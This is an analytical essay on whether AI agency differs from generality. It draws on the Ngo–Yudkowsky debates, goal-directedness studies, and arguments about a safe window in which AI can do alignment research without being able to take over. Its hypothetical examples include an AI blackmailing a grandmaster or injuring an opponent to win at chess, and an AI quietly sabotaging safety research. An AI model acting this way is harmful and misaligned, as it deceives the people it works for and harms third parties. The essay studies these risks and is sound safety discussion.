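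One person who replied to the proposal called it "weakly agentic", since it searches through fairly few options. This person thought it might be both useful and safe but saw no strong reason to expect that, because if the best thousand plans beat what people could come up with, some may be good enough to be dangerous. They thought the most important question was whether the process was trying to deceive its users. If it wasn't, users could add safeguards such as asking whether each plan was safe. Another, more dismissive reply argued that a plain language model would be bad at judging whether new engineering is feasible, and that somebody would have to make many scientific discoveries along the way, which takes goal-directed investigation. If that is right, the loop would have to start doing experiments long before it had a plan worth rating.

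The line between model and system isn't always clear either. A model that reasons at length before it answers can propose several plans, criticise them and choose one within a single request, so the loop is partly inside the model. This matters for safety because people can read the program in the example above and every plan and score that passes through it, but they can't read a choice made inside a neural network in the same way.

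### The switch outside the oracle

Oracles raise the same problem. In the second conversation, Ngo described a planner that receives a situation and a goal and returns a plan. The situation might be imaginary, so the planner isn't trying to achieve anything in the real world. Yudkowsky allowed that such a system could be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous. But he asked Ngo to imagine giving the same planner, with no internal changes, the real world as its "hypothetical" situation, so that it produced plans that work on real people.

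Soares expected some listeners to object that describing a plan is different from carrying it out. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that the planner was "only one line of outer shell command away" from being the thing they feared. A shell command is a typed instruction to a computer, and this one would send the plans straight to something that acts on them. A person could also pass the plans on. Yudkowsky saw no obvious difference in safety between sending an AI's DNA sequences for nanomachines directly to a laboratory and having somebody read them and retype them in an email.

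This is a strong argument against relying on the label "oracle". It is weaker as an argument that the oracle was an agent all along. The switch adds the power to act, and a single plan sent through it would still be inflexible, like a letter of instructions from someone who can't be reached. To get an agent that copes with surprises, somebody also has to send the results back and ask for a new plan. People may have good reasons not to do either. That is a safeguard, but it depends on everyone who has a copy of the oracle. (Yudkowsky has a further argument, that an oracle good enough to be useful must already contain a dangerous reasoner.)

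### Measuring goal-directedness

Success at a task is a poor measure of agency, because it mixes up ability and effort. The same is true of time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and compute it as

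goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (score with full use of abilities − random score)

A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it does no better than chance. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and a model with these measured abilities should average 17 cm. If its towers actually average 16.5 cm, it has achieved 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm improvement over chance, so it scores 0.75. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

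The experiments used a simulated world of three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height. Averaging 25 measurements would cut that error to a fifth. The researchers first tested each skill separately, for example by asking only for the height of one block. They then simulated how well a model with those skills should do on a larger task, and compared this with its actual performance. They ran eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind 30 times on every task.

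Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. They all took significantly fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. The models ranked roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of a model. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not nearly enough to close the gap.

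This is good evidence that language models, at least those of early 2025, can have an ability without being disposed to use it. But the test only covers goals that the user has set. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained the models to keep answers short, so some of the apparent laziness could be the pursuit of that goal instead. They also tried models that reason at length, but had to exclude them because they often made up the environment's responses instead of waiting for them.

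Other tests measure how firmly a system holds a goal. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes one by Chiappetta and Mahari, who based it partly on how American courts treat intent. On its scale for purpose, a system at level 0 only reacts. At level 1 it can restate its goal but is easily redirected, and at level 2 it keeps the goal within a single context or for a short time.

The evidence so far is all behavioural, but Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also looked inside a model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, navigate mazes of 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, one move at a time. It made the best possible move 97% of the time in the smallest mazes and 79% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched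 the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys in games are worth having.

The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the maze from the model's internal activity. The reconstructions got roughly 70% of squares right and usually put the model and its goal close to the right places. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the errors may therefore come from a poor map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal, although some moves would be right in the reconstructed maze by chance, since there are only four possible moves.

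Arghal and colleagues could also read some of the model's plans from its activity. Just before it moved, they could predict its next move 66% of the time. Before it had started to reason, they could predict all of its next five moves correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by guessing. That is some evidence of planning in the structural sense, over a very short distance, but it doesn't establish that the model was using the map they had found. The model's choice of moves didn't change when they altered the activity in single layers at the places where they had read the map. It changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the description of the maze or just before the answer.

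## Is "general versus narrow" the same contrast as "agentic versus not"?

The two contrasts are different. "General" and "narrow" describe how many different things a system can deal with, while "agentic" describes whether it chooses actions for their expected results. The language model in the maze experiments can also discuss poetry and write software, but the experiments measured how well it pursued one small goal. A program written only to solve mazes would pursue that goal more reliably and could do nothing else. People confuse the two contrasts partly because the systems that worry them most are both general and agentic, and partly because "general" has several meanings.

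### What "general" can mean

"General" can refer to breadth of training. A large language model learns from text about almost everything, whereas AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned from human games and from playing against itself. It can also refer to breadth of competence, the range of tasks a system does well. A third meaning is breadth of representation, the range of things a system can represent and reason about at all. A system is domain-bound if it can represent and act on only one restricted domain, such as positions on a chessboard.

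The three usually go together, but not always. A company could take a language model trained on much of the internet and train it further until it is superb at formal proofs and poor at everything else. Its competence would then be narrow, but it might still be able to represent mathematicians, the computers they use and the companies that pay them. A driverless car has one job, yet it has to keep track of cyclists and pedestrians. A small language model can represent almost any topic but may do hardly anything well.

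Most definitions of AGI are about competence. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which rates systems on performance and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. A "competent" general system, for example, must match at least the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

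Autonomy has its own scale in this scheme, running from a human doing everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose which level to use. A developer could build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone. Morris and colleagues would also class even a fully self-driving car as narrow. However, their scale describes how people and machines share the work, which is not quite agency in Ngo's sense, because a closely supervised system could still be planning towards a goal of its own.

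*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a theory of human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and weights each at 10%. Planning counts for 1%. The sample planning question is to arrange a two-week trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. GPT-5 got full marks for planning and 57% overall, with zero for storing long-term memories.

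The test doesn't measure autonomy. The paper uses a separate term, "Self-Sustaining AI", for a system that can run indefinitely by itself, acquire resources and defend its existence, and says that some such types of AI could arrive before or after AGI. But the test does measure several abilities that an agent needs, such as storing new memories. Without that ability, a system will have difficulty working on anything for weeks. A perfect score would therefore remove one obstacle to agency, but it wouldn't give the system any inclination to pursue a goal.

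Not everybody separates generality from agency. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. But the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, says the term became popular among researchers who thought their field had become too narrow. They were reacting to projects like Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue was as goal-directed as any agent in its search for winning moves, but these researchers thought it lacked breadth.

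Even apart from autonomy, "general" has no settled meaning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Judged on evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim passed under one of five families of definitions and failed under three. The fifth was inconclusive without evidence about jobs. One of the three it failed under measures how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how many it has. DeepMind's scheme also doesn't specify how many tasks a system must master before it stops being narrow. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a new list of cognitive abilities, on the grounds that existing tests still don't cover the full breadth of human thought.

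Researchers who study agents also disagree about whether generality is part of agency. *Defining AI Agents* uses five dimensions (interaction with an environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and coherence over time) and leaves generality out, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include it. Including it makes a chess program less of an agent because it only plays chess, which hides the difference between being narrow and not being agentic.

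### A system for every cell

If the two contrasts are different, there should be systems of all four kinds, and there are.

| | Weakly agentic, or not at all | Agentic |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A protein-structure predictor, such as AlphaFold | A chess engine, such as Stockfish |
| **General** | A language model answering one question | The same model running as a coding agent |

Morris and colleagues put AlphaFold and Stockfish in the same category, "Superhuman Narrow AI", because they rate what a system can do and ignore how it does it. The two programs work very differently. A chess engine considers each of its possible moves, then the replies to each, then its own next moves, and so on. In its simplest form it assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for it:

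value of a move = the lowest value among the positions that the opponent can reach by replying

A chess engine plays the move with the highest value. With about 35 legal moves in a typical position, looking two moves ahead for each side means examining some 1.5 million positions, though real engines skip most of them. After the opponent replies, the engine searches again from the new position. So it plans, chooses by expected results and adapts to surprises. It has no model of itself and considers nothing beyond the board, but within the game it is about as goal-directed as a system can be.

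AlphaFold, by contrast, only makes predictions. Training adjusted it to make fewer errors, but the finished program doesn't choose between actions or predict what will happen if a biologist believes its answer. If it searched for predictions that would please biologists, it would count as agentic.

The entry for a language model answering one question is the most debatable. It can cover a huge range of subjects, so it is clearly general. It can also compare several plans before it replies, so it isn't wholly without agency. But it stops once it has answered, without checking whether its advice worked or trying again.

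To turn the same model into a coding agent, somebody puts it in an agent loop that lets it read files, change them and run tests until the tests pass or the budget runs out. The model knows exactly what it knew before, so its generality hasn't changed, while the whole system has become much more agentic. (Developers also train models for this kind of work, and one without such training would probably lose the thread sooner.)

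Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored AI systems from 0 to 5 on each of their dimensions. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both got 3 for generality, but Claude scored one point higher on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity. A Waymo driverless car got only 2 for generality but matched or beat both language models on the other three dimensions. These scores are the researchers' judgements rather than measurements, and the two language models differ in more than their tools, but the scores still fit the table well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one model's profile can vary greatly with its tools and surroundings.

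The four kinds of system in the table may not all be able to perform a pivotal task. Ngo hopes for a system that is general but not agentic (lower left), while Yudkowsky thinks that sufficiently difficult work pushes a system into the agentic column on the right. Both can accept that the first such system will be general and still disagree about whether it will be agentic.

### Sorting the attributes of Type A and Type B

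Taking the attributes of Type A and Type B one at a time shows how far the two lists match either contrast.

| Attribute | Type | Which contrast does it fit? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | A | General/narrow | It is one end of that contrast |
| Planning | A | Agentic | Comparing courses of action is part of agency, even on a chessboard |
| Motivational | A | Agentic | It concerns what a system is disposed to pursue |
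| Agentic | A | Agentic | By definition |
| Models the world | A | Mostly general/narrow | It concerns what a system can represent, though agents need some model too |
| Intelligent | A | Neither | It describes a level of ability |
| Basic | B | Neither | It describes how simple or advanced a system is |
| Pattern-matching | B | Agentic, at the low end | Ngo used it for the part of intelligence that needs no agency |
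| Narrow | B | General/narrow | It is the other end of that contrast |
| Dumb | B | Neither | It describes a level of ability |
| Domain-specific | B | General/narrow | It limits what a system can do or represent |
| Constrained | B | Neither | It describes limits that people place on a system's use |
| Boxed | B | Neither | It describes how people keep a system apart from the world |

Only four of the thirteen attributes belong to the general/narrow contrast. Four others belong to the agentic/non-agentic contrast, and the remaining five would apply equally well to either kind of system.

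"Models the world" is the hardest to classify. A weather-forecasting program models the whole atmosphere without pursuing any goals, so a large model of the world doesn't make a system an agent. But an agent can only pursue outcomes it can represent, so a detailed model of people and institutions makes many more goals possible, including dangerous ones.

A pattern-matching system can also be general, although "pattern-matching" sounds like something small. A language model may have learned patterns from every field of human knowledge. If it mostly continues those patterns and does little planning, it combines generality from one list with pattern-matching from the other. Ngo's hope, which he put in terms of comparative advantage, fits this combination much better than it fits Type B as a whole.

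### Why a chess engine is safe

Several commenters on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* tried to explain why chess programs have never caused a disaster. Chess engines have goals in the sense that matters here, because they choose moves entirely for their expected contribution to winning, so a lack of goals can't be the explanation. One commenter's better explanation is that programmers can describe the engine's whole search space and confine the engine to it.

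The chess engine can output only legal moves, so it can't make threats or offer bribes. It can represent only chess positions, which don't include a grandmaster who might be frightened or a power cable that someone might unplug. Its programmers can also specify exactly which positions are wins, because a win means checkmate. In a larger world, it would be very hard to write down everything that people mean by winning properly.

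More computing power therefore doesn't make the engine more dangerous. Suppose the engine chooses the move *a* that leads to the position *s* with the highest value *U*(*s*). A faster computer lets it examine more positions and estimate their values better. But the list of possible moves and the definition of a win stay the same, and *s* can still only be a chess position, so Stockfish would only produce a chess move however long it ran.

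AlphaFold is safe for a different reason. It doesn't select actions for their results. People could misuse AlphaFold's predictions, and a chess engine can help someone cheat in a tournament, but neither program will try to do harm.

Another commenter turned the argument into two requirements for using a tool to perform a pivotal task. The environment must be small enough for people to state their goal accurately, and the AI must be unable to infer that a larger environment exists. Otherwise, people need some way to verify that its proposals won't have disastrous effects. The commenter admitted to being almost certainly overconfident about this, but the requirements are still useful because the commenter stated them without mentioning intelligence or how many tasks a system can do.

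### Telling a general system to win at chess

A good test of this explanation is to keep the goal the same and remove the restrictions. Suppose somebody asks a very capable general system for the plan most likely to beat a grandmaster, and it can reply with any text. One commenter imagined how the system might reason. A plan that relies on good chess might fail, because the user could blunder or have a heart attack halfway through. The system therefore tells the user to ask the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went. The grandmaster realises that somebody knows about his affair, and tries to lose as gracefully as he can.

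This system has the same goal as the chess engine, but it can represent the grandmaster's private life, and its advice can affect that life. "Win" also no longer means what the user had in mind, because the user took for granted that it excluded a long list of things nobody does to win at chess.

Penalising the system for thinking doesn't obviously help. One participant argued that if the penalty is heavy, the system may save effort by handing the problem to another AI. If it is light, the system may find a good way to play and then take extra measures to make sure it wins, such as injuring the opponent before the match. A penalty in between might work in principle, but the designers would have to know beforehand how much thinking the task should take.

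Restricting a system's outputs does help. If the general system plays online through a website that accepts only one legal move each turn, it may know all about Madrid but can't mention it. Choosing one of 35 moves conveys about five bits, so a 40-move game conveys around 200 bits, all in the form of chess moves. Restricting what a system can do can therefore partly replace restricting what it can represent. This works for chess because a move is all anybody wants from the system. A cure for cancer or a research programme in alignment would take a great deal of text, which could affect the world in ways its readers don't foresee.

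A coding agent faces even fewer restrictions. If it has access to the computer running the game, it could use Stockfish to choose its moves or change the file that records the position. The commenter who gave the first explanation noted that people behave similarly, since someone who had to produce excellent chess quickly would get a copy of Stockfish rather than spend years learning to play.

These examples show what such a system could do, but not whether it would do it. A general system that already plays brilliant chess may just play, since that is the easiest way to win. The same commenter accepted this for problems that are easy relative to the system's resources, but not for most things worth doing. Ngo replied that highly agentic systems would do a task better, but that a system can do it very well without being highly agentic. Training for very good performance therefore might not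 produce highly agentic systems. This is a reasonable answer about what kind of system training will produce, but it doesn't show that a general system would be safe in the way the engine is, no matter how hard it searches.

A theorem-prover that can represent only formal statements is safe for the same reason as a chess engine. A prover built from a language model isn't safe for that reason, because its training text included a great deal about mathematicians and computers. It may still be quite safe if a program checks its proofs and discards everything else, or if it has no tendency to do anything but prove theorems, but people would have to verify whichever of these its safety depends on.

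### Where the labels mislead and where they help

A narrow system can have goals, as chess engines do, even though the word "narrow" suggests otherwise. Missing this matters when somebody extends a successful narrow system. A company might take a planner that works well on a simulated supply chain and give it a model of the real one, including suppliers, customs officials and rival firms. Nobody has added any goals, but the planner can now consider plans that deceive people.

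"General" misleads in the opposite direction, by suggesting a system with plans of its own. If the first AI to perform a pivotal task has broad knowledge and is good at most kinds of intellectual work, that won't prove Yudkowsky right, because Ngo expects generality too. It would count against Ngo if the system also had to pursue large goals over a long period to succeed.

The labels are still useful. If "narrow" means domain-bound, it identifies systems that people can trust even when the systems search very hard for a result. Generality in the sense of broad representation is also a reason for caution, because it supplies knowledge that an ambitious agent would need. Turning a question-answering model into an agent may take only some extra software and training, whereas nobody can turn Stockfish into a threat to the world by running it in a loop.

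### Rules that exempt narrow AI

Lawmakers who want to restrict dangerous AI have to decide which of these properties to restrict. A law against general systems would cover a language model that only answers questions, and a law against agentic systems would cover chess engines. Mitchell told Scientific American that different definitions of AGI could change how policies apply, and the computer scientist Pei Wang thought it impossible to write a regulation that fits all of them.

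Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor, treats these properties as separate dimensions. *At the threshold*, a chapter of his 2025 essay *Keep The Future Human*, defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and tasks, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He reads AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence" and considers the danger greatest when all three are high, a combination he thought only humans had at the time. His scheme gives "intelligent" and "dumb" their own dimension, which the comparison of Type A with Type B did not.

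Keep The Future Human proposes, in a later chapter called *Engineering the future*, that AI systems be treated according to how many of three dimensions they are high on: autonomy, generality and capability. Systems high on only one are the least problematic, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo (capable). Systems high on two would need major efforts to manage. Nobody should build a system high on all three, at least until people can guarantee that it is safe. Under this proposal, developers could still build narrow systems, even superhuman ones, powerful general oracles, and general systems that don't exceed human ability. Caps on computing power would help to prevent superintelligence.

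Aguirre expects this to sacrifice surprisingly little. He argues that giving physicists better tools matters more than building an artificial physicist, though he accepts that cures for some diseases would come later. He would also let people combine AI components with ordinary software into a highly general and highly capable system, provided that people can follow how the parts work together. If the system acts by itself, its makers would have to give a numerical estimate of its probability of failure and justify it.

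Aguirre lists AlphaGo as merely capable, but elsewhere he describes Go programs as superhuman agents, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave AlphaGo the same autonomy score as Claude with tools. It should probably count as high on two dimensions. Yet Aguirre is right that it needs no special management, because everything it can do takes place on a Go board. Autonomy in a tiny domain adds very little danger, so counting how many dimensions are high is misleading.

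The exemption for narrow AI has a different weakness, which is that people could do terrible things with a narrow system. Hendrycks and colleagues list "Pandemic AI", which could engineer new pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI", which could attack power grids, among the types that might arrive before AGI, and either might be narrow. Morris and colleagues also expect the risks of narrow systems to come mainly from human actions. Aguirre says that being a tool doesn't make something safe, and he wants strict limits on which powerful systems companies may release to the public. It makes sense to exempt narrow AI from a ban on runaway agents, but it should still be subject to rules about weapons.

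Permitting general oracles is harder to defend. A capable oracle is already highly general and intelligent, and someone can give it much of the autonomy it lacks by running it in an agent loop. Regulators would therefore have to track how people run a model as well as what it can do. A cap on the computing power used in training wouldn't separate oracles from agents, because the same model can be run as either.

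## What does "first" mean, and why speak of comparative advantage?

Ngo preferred to say that the system he hoped for has a strong comparative advantage in the task, relative to humans, rather than call it "narrow". For example, a system has a comparative advantage in mathematics over politics if it compares better with human mathematicians than with human politicians, whether it is good or bad at both.

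This allows for a system that is broad but lopsided, which is what Ngo had in mind for an AI scientist. He hoped it would be much worse at takeover-type tasks, which require gaining and keeping power over people and resources against opposition. He even thought that when people call a system agentic, they mean roughly that it has a comparative advantage in these tasks.

That is a looser idea than choosing actions by their expected results. A chess engine chooses its moves that way, yet it couldn't take over anything. But Ngo's version picks out the systems people are worried about, and researchers could in principle measure it without looking inside the system.

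This kind of comparison doesn't measure how good the system is in absolute terms. A grandmaster may be far better at chess than at driving and still drive well. Ngo accepted that his reasoning would eventually stop being useful, because systems would become general and agentic enough to take over easily even if they were better at other things. He wanted to know whether it would still be useful for the first systems able to do a pivotal task. He took Yudkowsky's answer to be no, because Yudkowsky thinks intelligence and agency are very strongly linked. Ngo was less sure, partly because evolution had pushed humans so hard towards agency.

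### An analogy from evolution

To explain what he meant, Ngo imagined somebody watching evolution and wondering whether the first animals to take over the world would already have solved the Riemann hypothesis. Humans had not, since they spread across the planet thousands of years before Riemann stated it in 1859. Ngo argued that human intelligence is general but suited more to building civilisations than to mathematics. He hopes AI will do things in the opposite order, because developers can direct its intelligence towards other things.

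A commenter objected that people may have solved the problem late because they weren't very interested in it, so the order in which a species does two things is a poor guide to which is harder for it. The commenter proposed comparing a set of alternative histories in which humanity's main goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis with a set in which its main goal is to take over the world. If humans are better suited to takeover, they should on average achieve it sooner in the second set than they find the proof in the first. The commenter also wanted to distinguish species that merely haven't solved the problem from species that never could, and noted that insects and their relatives, or even plants, arguably took over the world before humans did.

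We can only imagine running this test on humanity, but doing so raises another difficulty. People who wanted the proof above all else would still need writing, schools and enough food to support mathematicians, so they might have to build much of a civilisation first. An AI would start with all of that in place, so although the analogy shows that a general intelligence can reach different goals at very different times, it's weak evidence about the order in which AI will reach them.

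Ngo had made a related argument about chimpanzees in the document he and Yudkowsky annotated in September 2021. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and he thought the two lineages had separated too recently for the basic method of thinking to have changed much. He attributed most of the gap in ability to chimpanzee intelligence being aimed at things other than learning economically valuable skills. Beth Barnes, another participant, doubted that this carries over to AI. She found it plausible that predicting the world and influencing it have much more in common than surviving among chimpanzees has with doing science. If she is right, training a system to understand the world would also give it much of what it needs to change the world.

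In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that an AI as good at science as Einstein should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but he thought that people who don't know what the two abilities have in common will overestimate how far an AI can advance in science without also becoming able to take over. Ngo replied that people also tend to make the opposite mistake, lumping abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky granted this too, saying that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind able to see could also hear. Both biases are real, but we can't tell which is larger just from knowing that they exist.

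### How large does the disadvantage have to be?

A little arithmetic makes Ngo's hope more exact. Let *r* be a system's research ability and *t* its takeover ability, each measured on a scale where 1 is the level of a strong human team. Let *R* be the research ability that the pivotal task requires, and *T* the takeover ability at which a system could really seize power. A safe window exists only if people can build some system for which

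*r* ≥ *R* and *t* < *T*

Now suppose that takeover ability rises in proportion to research ability, so that *t* = *k* × *r*. If *k* is below 1, the system has a comparative disadvantage at takeover. When the system becomes just able to do the pivotal task, its research ability is *R* and its takeover ability is *k* × *R*. That is below *T* only if

*k* < *T* ÷ *R*

If *T* is 3, *k* must be below 0.75 when *R* is 4 and below 0.3 when *R* is 10. The table shows a system that is half as good at takeover as at research.

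| Research ability needed (*R*) | Takeover threshold (*T*) | *k* must be below | Safe window if *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | *r* from 4 up to 6 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | None |
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 | *r* from 10 up to 12 |

The system is equally lopsided in every row, but whether anyone can use it safely depends on how hard the pivotal task is and how hard it is to take over the world. Ngo could therefore be right about comparative advantage even if Yudkowsky is right that no safe system can perform the task.

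These numbers are only an illustration. Nobody has measured *R* or *T*, and nobody knows how to put research and takeover on such scales.

The closest published idea is the "sweet spot" described in Carlsmith's 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, where AI systems are capable enough to radically improve humanity's handling of AI risk but still have no option to disempower humanity, given people's efforts to prevent it. Carlsmith mostly treats capability as a single quantity, as a deliberate simplification. On a single scale, there can be a sweet spot only if *R* is lower than *T*. Comparative advantage involves two scales, so it allows a sweet spot even when *R* is higher, as in the table's first row.

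Carlsmith says the sweet spot may not exist, because AI might become able to disempower people at the same level of capability at which it becomes really useful, or even earlier. He also says that different kinds of help may have different sweet spots, since helping governments to coordinate might take less capability than alignment research. In the terms used here, each task has its own *R*. In a discussion on LessWrong, Simon Lermen compared alignment to an excavation that may be all sand or may reach bedrock after the first few feet. Enough fairly ordinary AI researchers could shovel the sand, but bedrock would take breakthroughs of genius. He thought bedrock was more likely, which would make *R* high and the window small or nonexistent.

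### What the arithmetic leaves out

In reality *k* would not stay constant. Carl Shulman suggested in the 2021 comments that making fewer errors per step in a long chain of reasoning could bring disproportionate gains in fields such as strategy and persuasion. Suppose a plan has 100 steps and fails if any step fails. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the plan about 0.6% of the time, but at 99% it will succeed about 37% of the time. A system could therefore go from harmless to dangerous after a seemingly small improvement. But Shulman also mentioned programming and engineering, so research ability might jump in the same way.

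People can raise the takeover threshold, *T*, through better computer security and closer monitoring, and Carlsmith thinks AI itself could help with both. A commenter on a response to *AGI Ruin* proposed asking a language model for the alignment textbook that ten mathematicians like Terence Tao would write after twenty years of work. People would have the model write several textbooks, wiping its memory between attempts, and check them against one another. The commenter argued that humans evolved to resist deception but not to do mathematics, so an AI improving evenly at everything would surpass them at mathematics long before it could fool them.

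Others doubted that such a gap exists. One replied that an alignment textbook has to explain how to secure an AI against attack, and that an author who understood security that well would also be superhumanly good at deceiving people. The proposer answered that some researchers are excellent at computer security but have little of the social knowledge that deception requires. This answer is reasonable for human levels of skill, but the proposer admitted not knowing how far above that level it holds.

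The most important simplification is that *t* measures only what a system could do. A system with *t* above *T* is outside the window, yet it would be safe if it had no wish to take over. A hostile system inside the window could not seize power, but it could quietly do bad work. Carlsmith lists sabotage of safety research among his main worries about relying on AI for that research.

People often conflate an AI's inability to rebel with its lack of a motive to. Rogero (2025), in *We won’t get AIs smart enough to solve alignment but too dumb to rebel*, argues that the range of capability between those two points is tiny, if it exists at all. He puts the probability above 90% that any AI smart enough to solve alignment would also be smart enough to wonder why it should. He gives only a 2% chance that AI companies will find and maintain a level at which an AI can solve alignment but fails to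 notice and act on its own misaligned goals. But much of his argument is about noticing, and an AI that notices its goals differ from its makers' may still be unable to act on them.

Ryan Greenblatt, whose thought experiment Rogero was criticising, agreed that AIs able to outperform the top human experts at safety research could probably take over if people deployed them widely for several years without strong countermeasures. But he thought it reasonably likely that such AIs would not conspire against people, even after they understood their own motives well. He also expected weaker AIs to do a good deal of useful safety work under close control, without replacing human researchers altogether. So he relied partly on the window and partly on good motives. Rogero replied that if people could reliably give a powerful AI good motives, they would not need it to solve alignment. Greenblatt answered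 that an AI just capable enough to take over the research should be much easier to align than a vastly superhuman one.

### What kinds of systems will people actually build?

The window in the arithmetic exists if people "can build" a suitable system, but it matters a great deal whether that means with present methods or with any methods. Yudkowsky told Ngo that much of his concern was about what happens first, especially if it happens while AI still resembles modern machine learning, rather than about what is possible in principle. He imagined that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing simple methods that really work, people could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. In *AGI Ruin* he likewise wrote that he didn't consider any of the difficulties impossible to overcome, given a hundred years and unlimited retries.

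A proof that a superhuman scientist with no interest in power could exist would therefore not refute him. The possibility of a dangerous scientist doesn't refute Ngo either, because he wanted to know what kind of system will be able to do the task first, and a dangerous system could be possible without being first.

Some of the systems that could succeed are more likely than others to do so first. Yudkowsky argued that methods which scale easily tend to do interesting things first, and that developers can easily push the resulting systems further, into the range where they become dangerous. By "cranking up" an AGI he meant, for example, letting its loops run longer on more GPUs, and he expected the system that kills everyone to have a setting that makes it more dangerous. He observed in 2021 that people could run MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, at a greater search depth, but couldn't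 do that with GPT-3. This was part of why he thought AGI would probably not look exactly like GPT-3.

Some language models now have something like this dial. James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Forethought, 2026) distinguishes two ways a model can benefit from extra computing power while it works on a task. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 improved only up to about the largest amount they had used on a task in training. Some newer models keep improving far beyond that amount. One trained with at most 100,000 units of written reasoning per task might still benefit from a million or a billion. Tillman thinks AI companies began to master this only in the past year, and perhaps only in some fields.

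This gives Yudkowsky's argument more force against language models than it had in 2021. But Tillman also expects the effect to be larger where a system can easily recognise partial progress, as in mathematics or hacking. Extra computing power might therefore improve formal research more than it improves politics or persuasion, which would lower *k*. However, it might also improve hacking, which is useful for taking over.

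### Able, known to be able, and used

"First" can also refer to when a system becomes able to do the pivotal task, when people learn that it can, or when somebody uses it to do the task. The same system need not be first in all three senses.

A system may be able to do a task long before anyone finds out, perhaps because nobody has asked it properly or used enough computing power on the attempt. Tillman warns that models which keep improving with more computing power are much harder to test for dangerous abilities, since a model that fails a test might pass with a thousand times as much. Takeover ability can go unnoticed just as research ability can, so developers could believe they are still inside the window after they have left it.

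How soon people recognise the ability depends on the task. A program could confirm the proof of a theorem the same day, but people would have to judge a solution to alignment. Rogero quotes a colleague who expects slightly superhuman AIs to get visibly stuck or admit they are stuck, to work against their users, or to be confidently wrong. A confidently wrong answer could look very much like success to the people judging it.

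Then somebody has to decide to use the system, and its owners may keep improving it in the meantime. In the table's first row, the window runs from a research ability of 4 up to 6. If the developers have reached 7 by the time they act, the system's takeover ability is 3.5, which is above the threshold of 3. In this example, the first system *used* for the task is unsafe, even though the first system *able* to do it was safe. The developers could go back to the earlier version if they have kept it and know that it was good enough. Safety therefore depends on which system people use, although most of the debate is about the first one able to do the task.

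### How long does the window last?

A window can close because the developers' own systems become too capable, or because somebody else builds a dangerous one.

The time before their own systems become too capable depends on how fast research ability grows. It has to grow by half to get from 4 to 6, which takes about seven months if it doubles every year and a little over two months if it doubles every four months. Better defences add time. If *T* doubles from 3 to 6, the window extends up to 12 instead of 6, which adds one doubling time. On this model, any given improvement in defences adds less time as AI progress gets faster.

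Yudkowsky expected less than five years to pass between AGI that is strangely close to human level and AGI that would destroy the world if somebody cranked it up. Since people don't agree on what counts as AGI, it would be hard to say when those five years began. Rogero thinks companies racing for greater capabilities would "blow right past" any sweet spot.

Carlsmith would like developers to slow down inside the sweet spot, because time is worth more when capable AIs can help use it. But he acknowledges that if developers plan to race to that point and then slow down, people may reasonably doubt that anyone will slow down in time. Earlier restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have had some practice. He also worries that AI may become able to speed up AI development well before it can do much for safety, in which case developers would move through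 the sweet spot fastest just when they most needed to stay in it.

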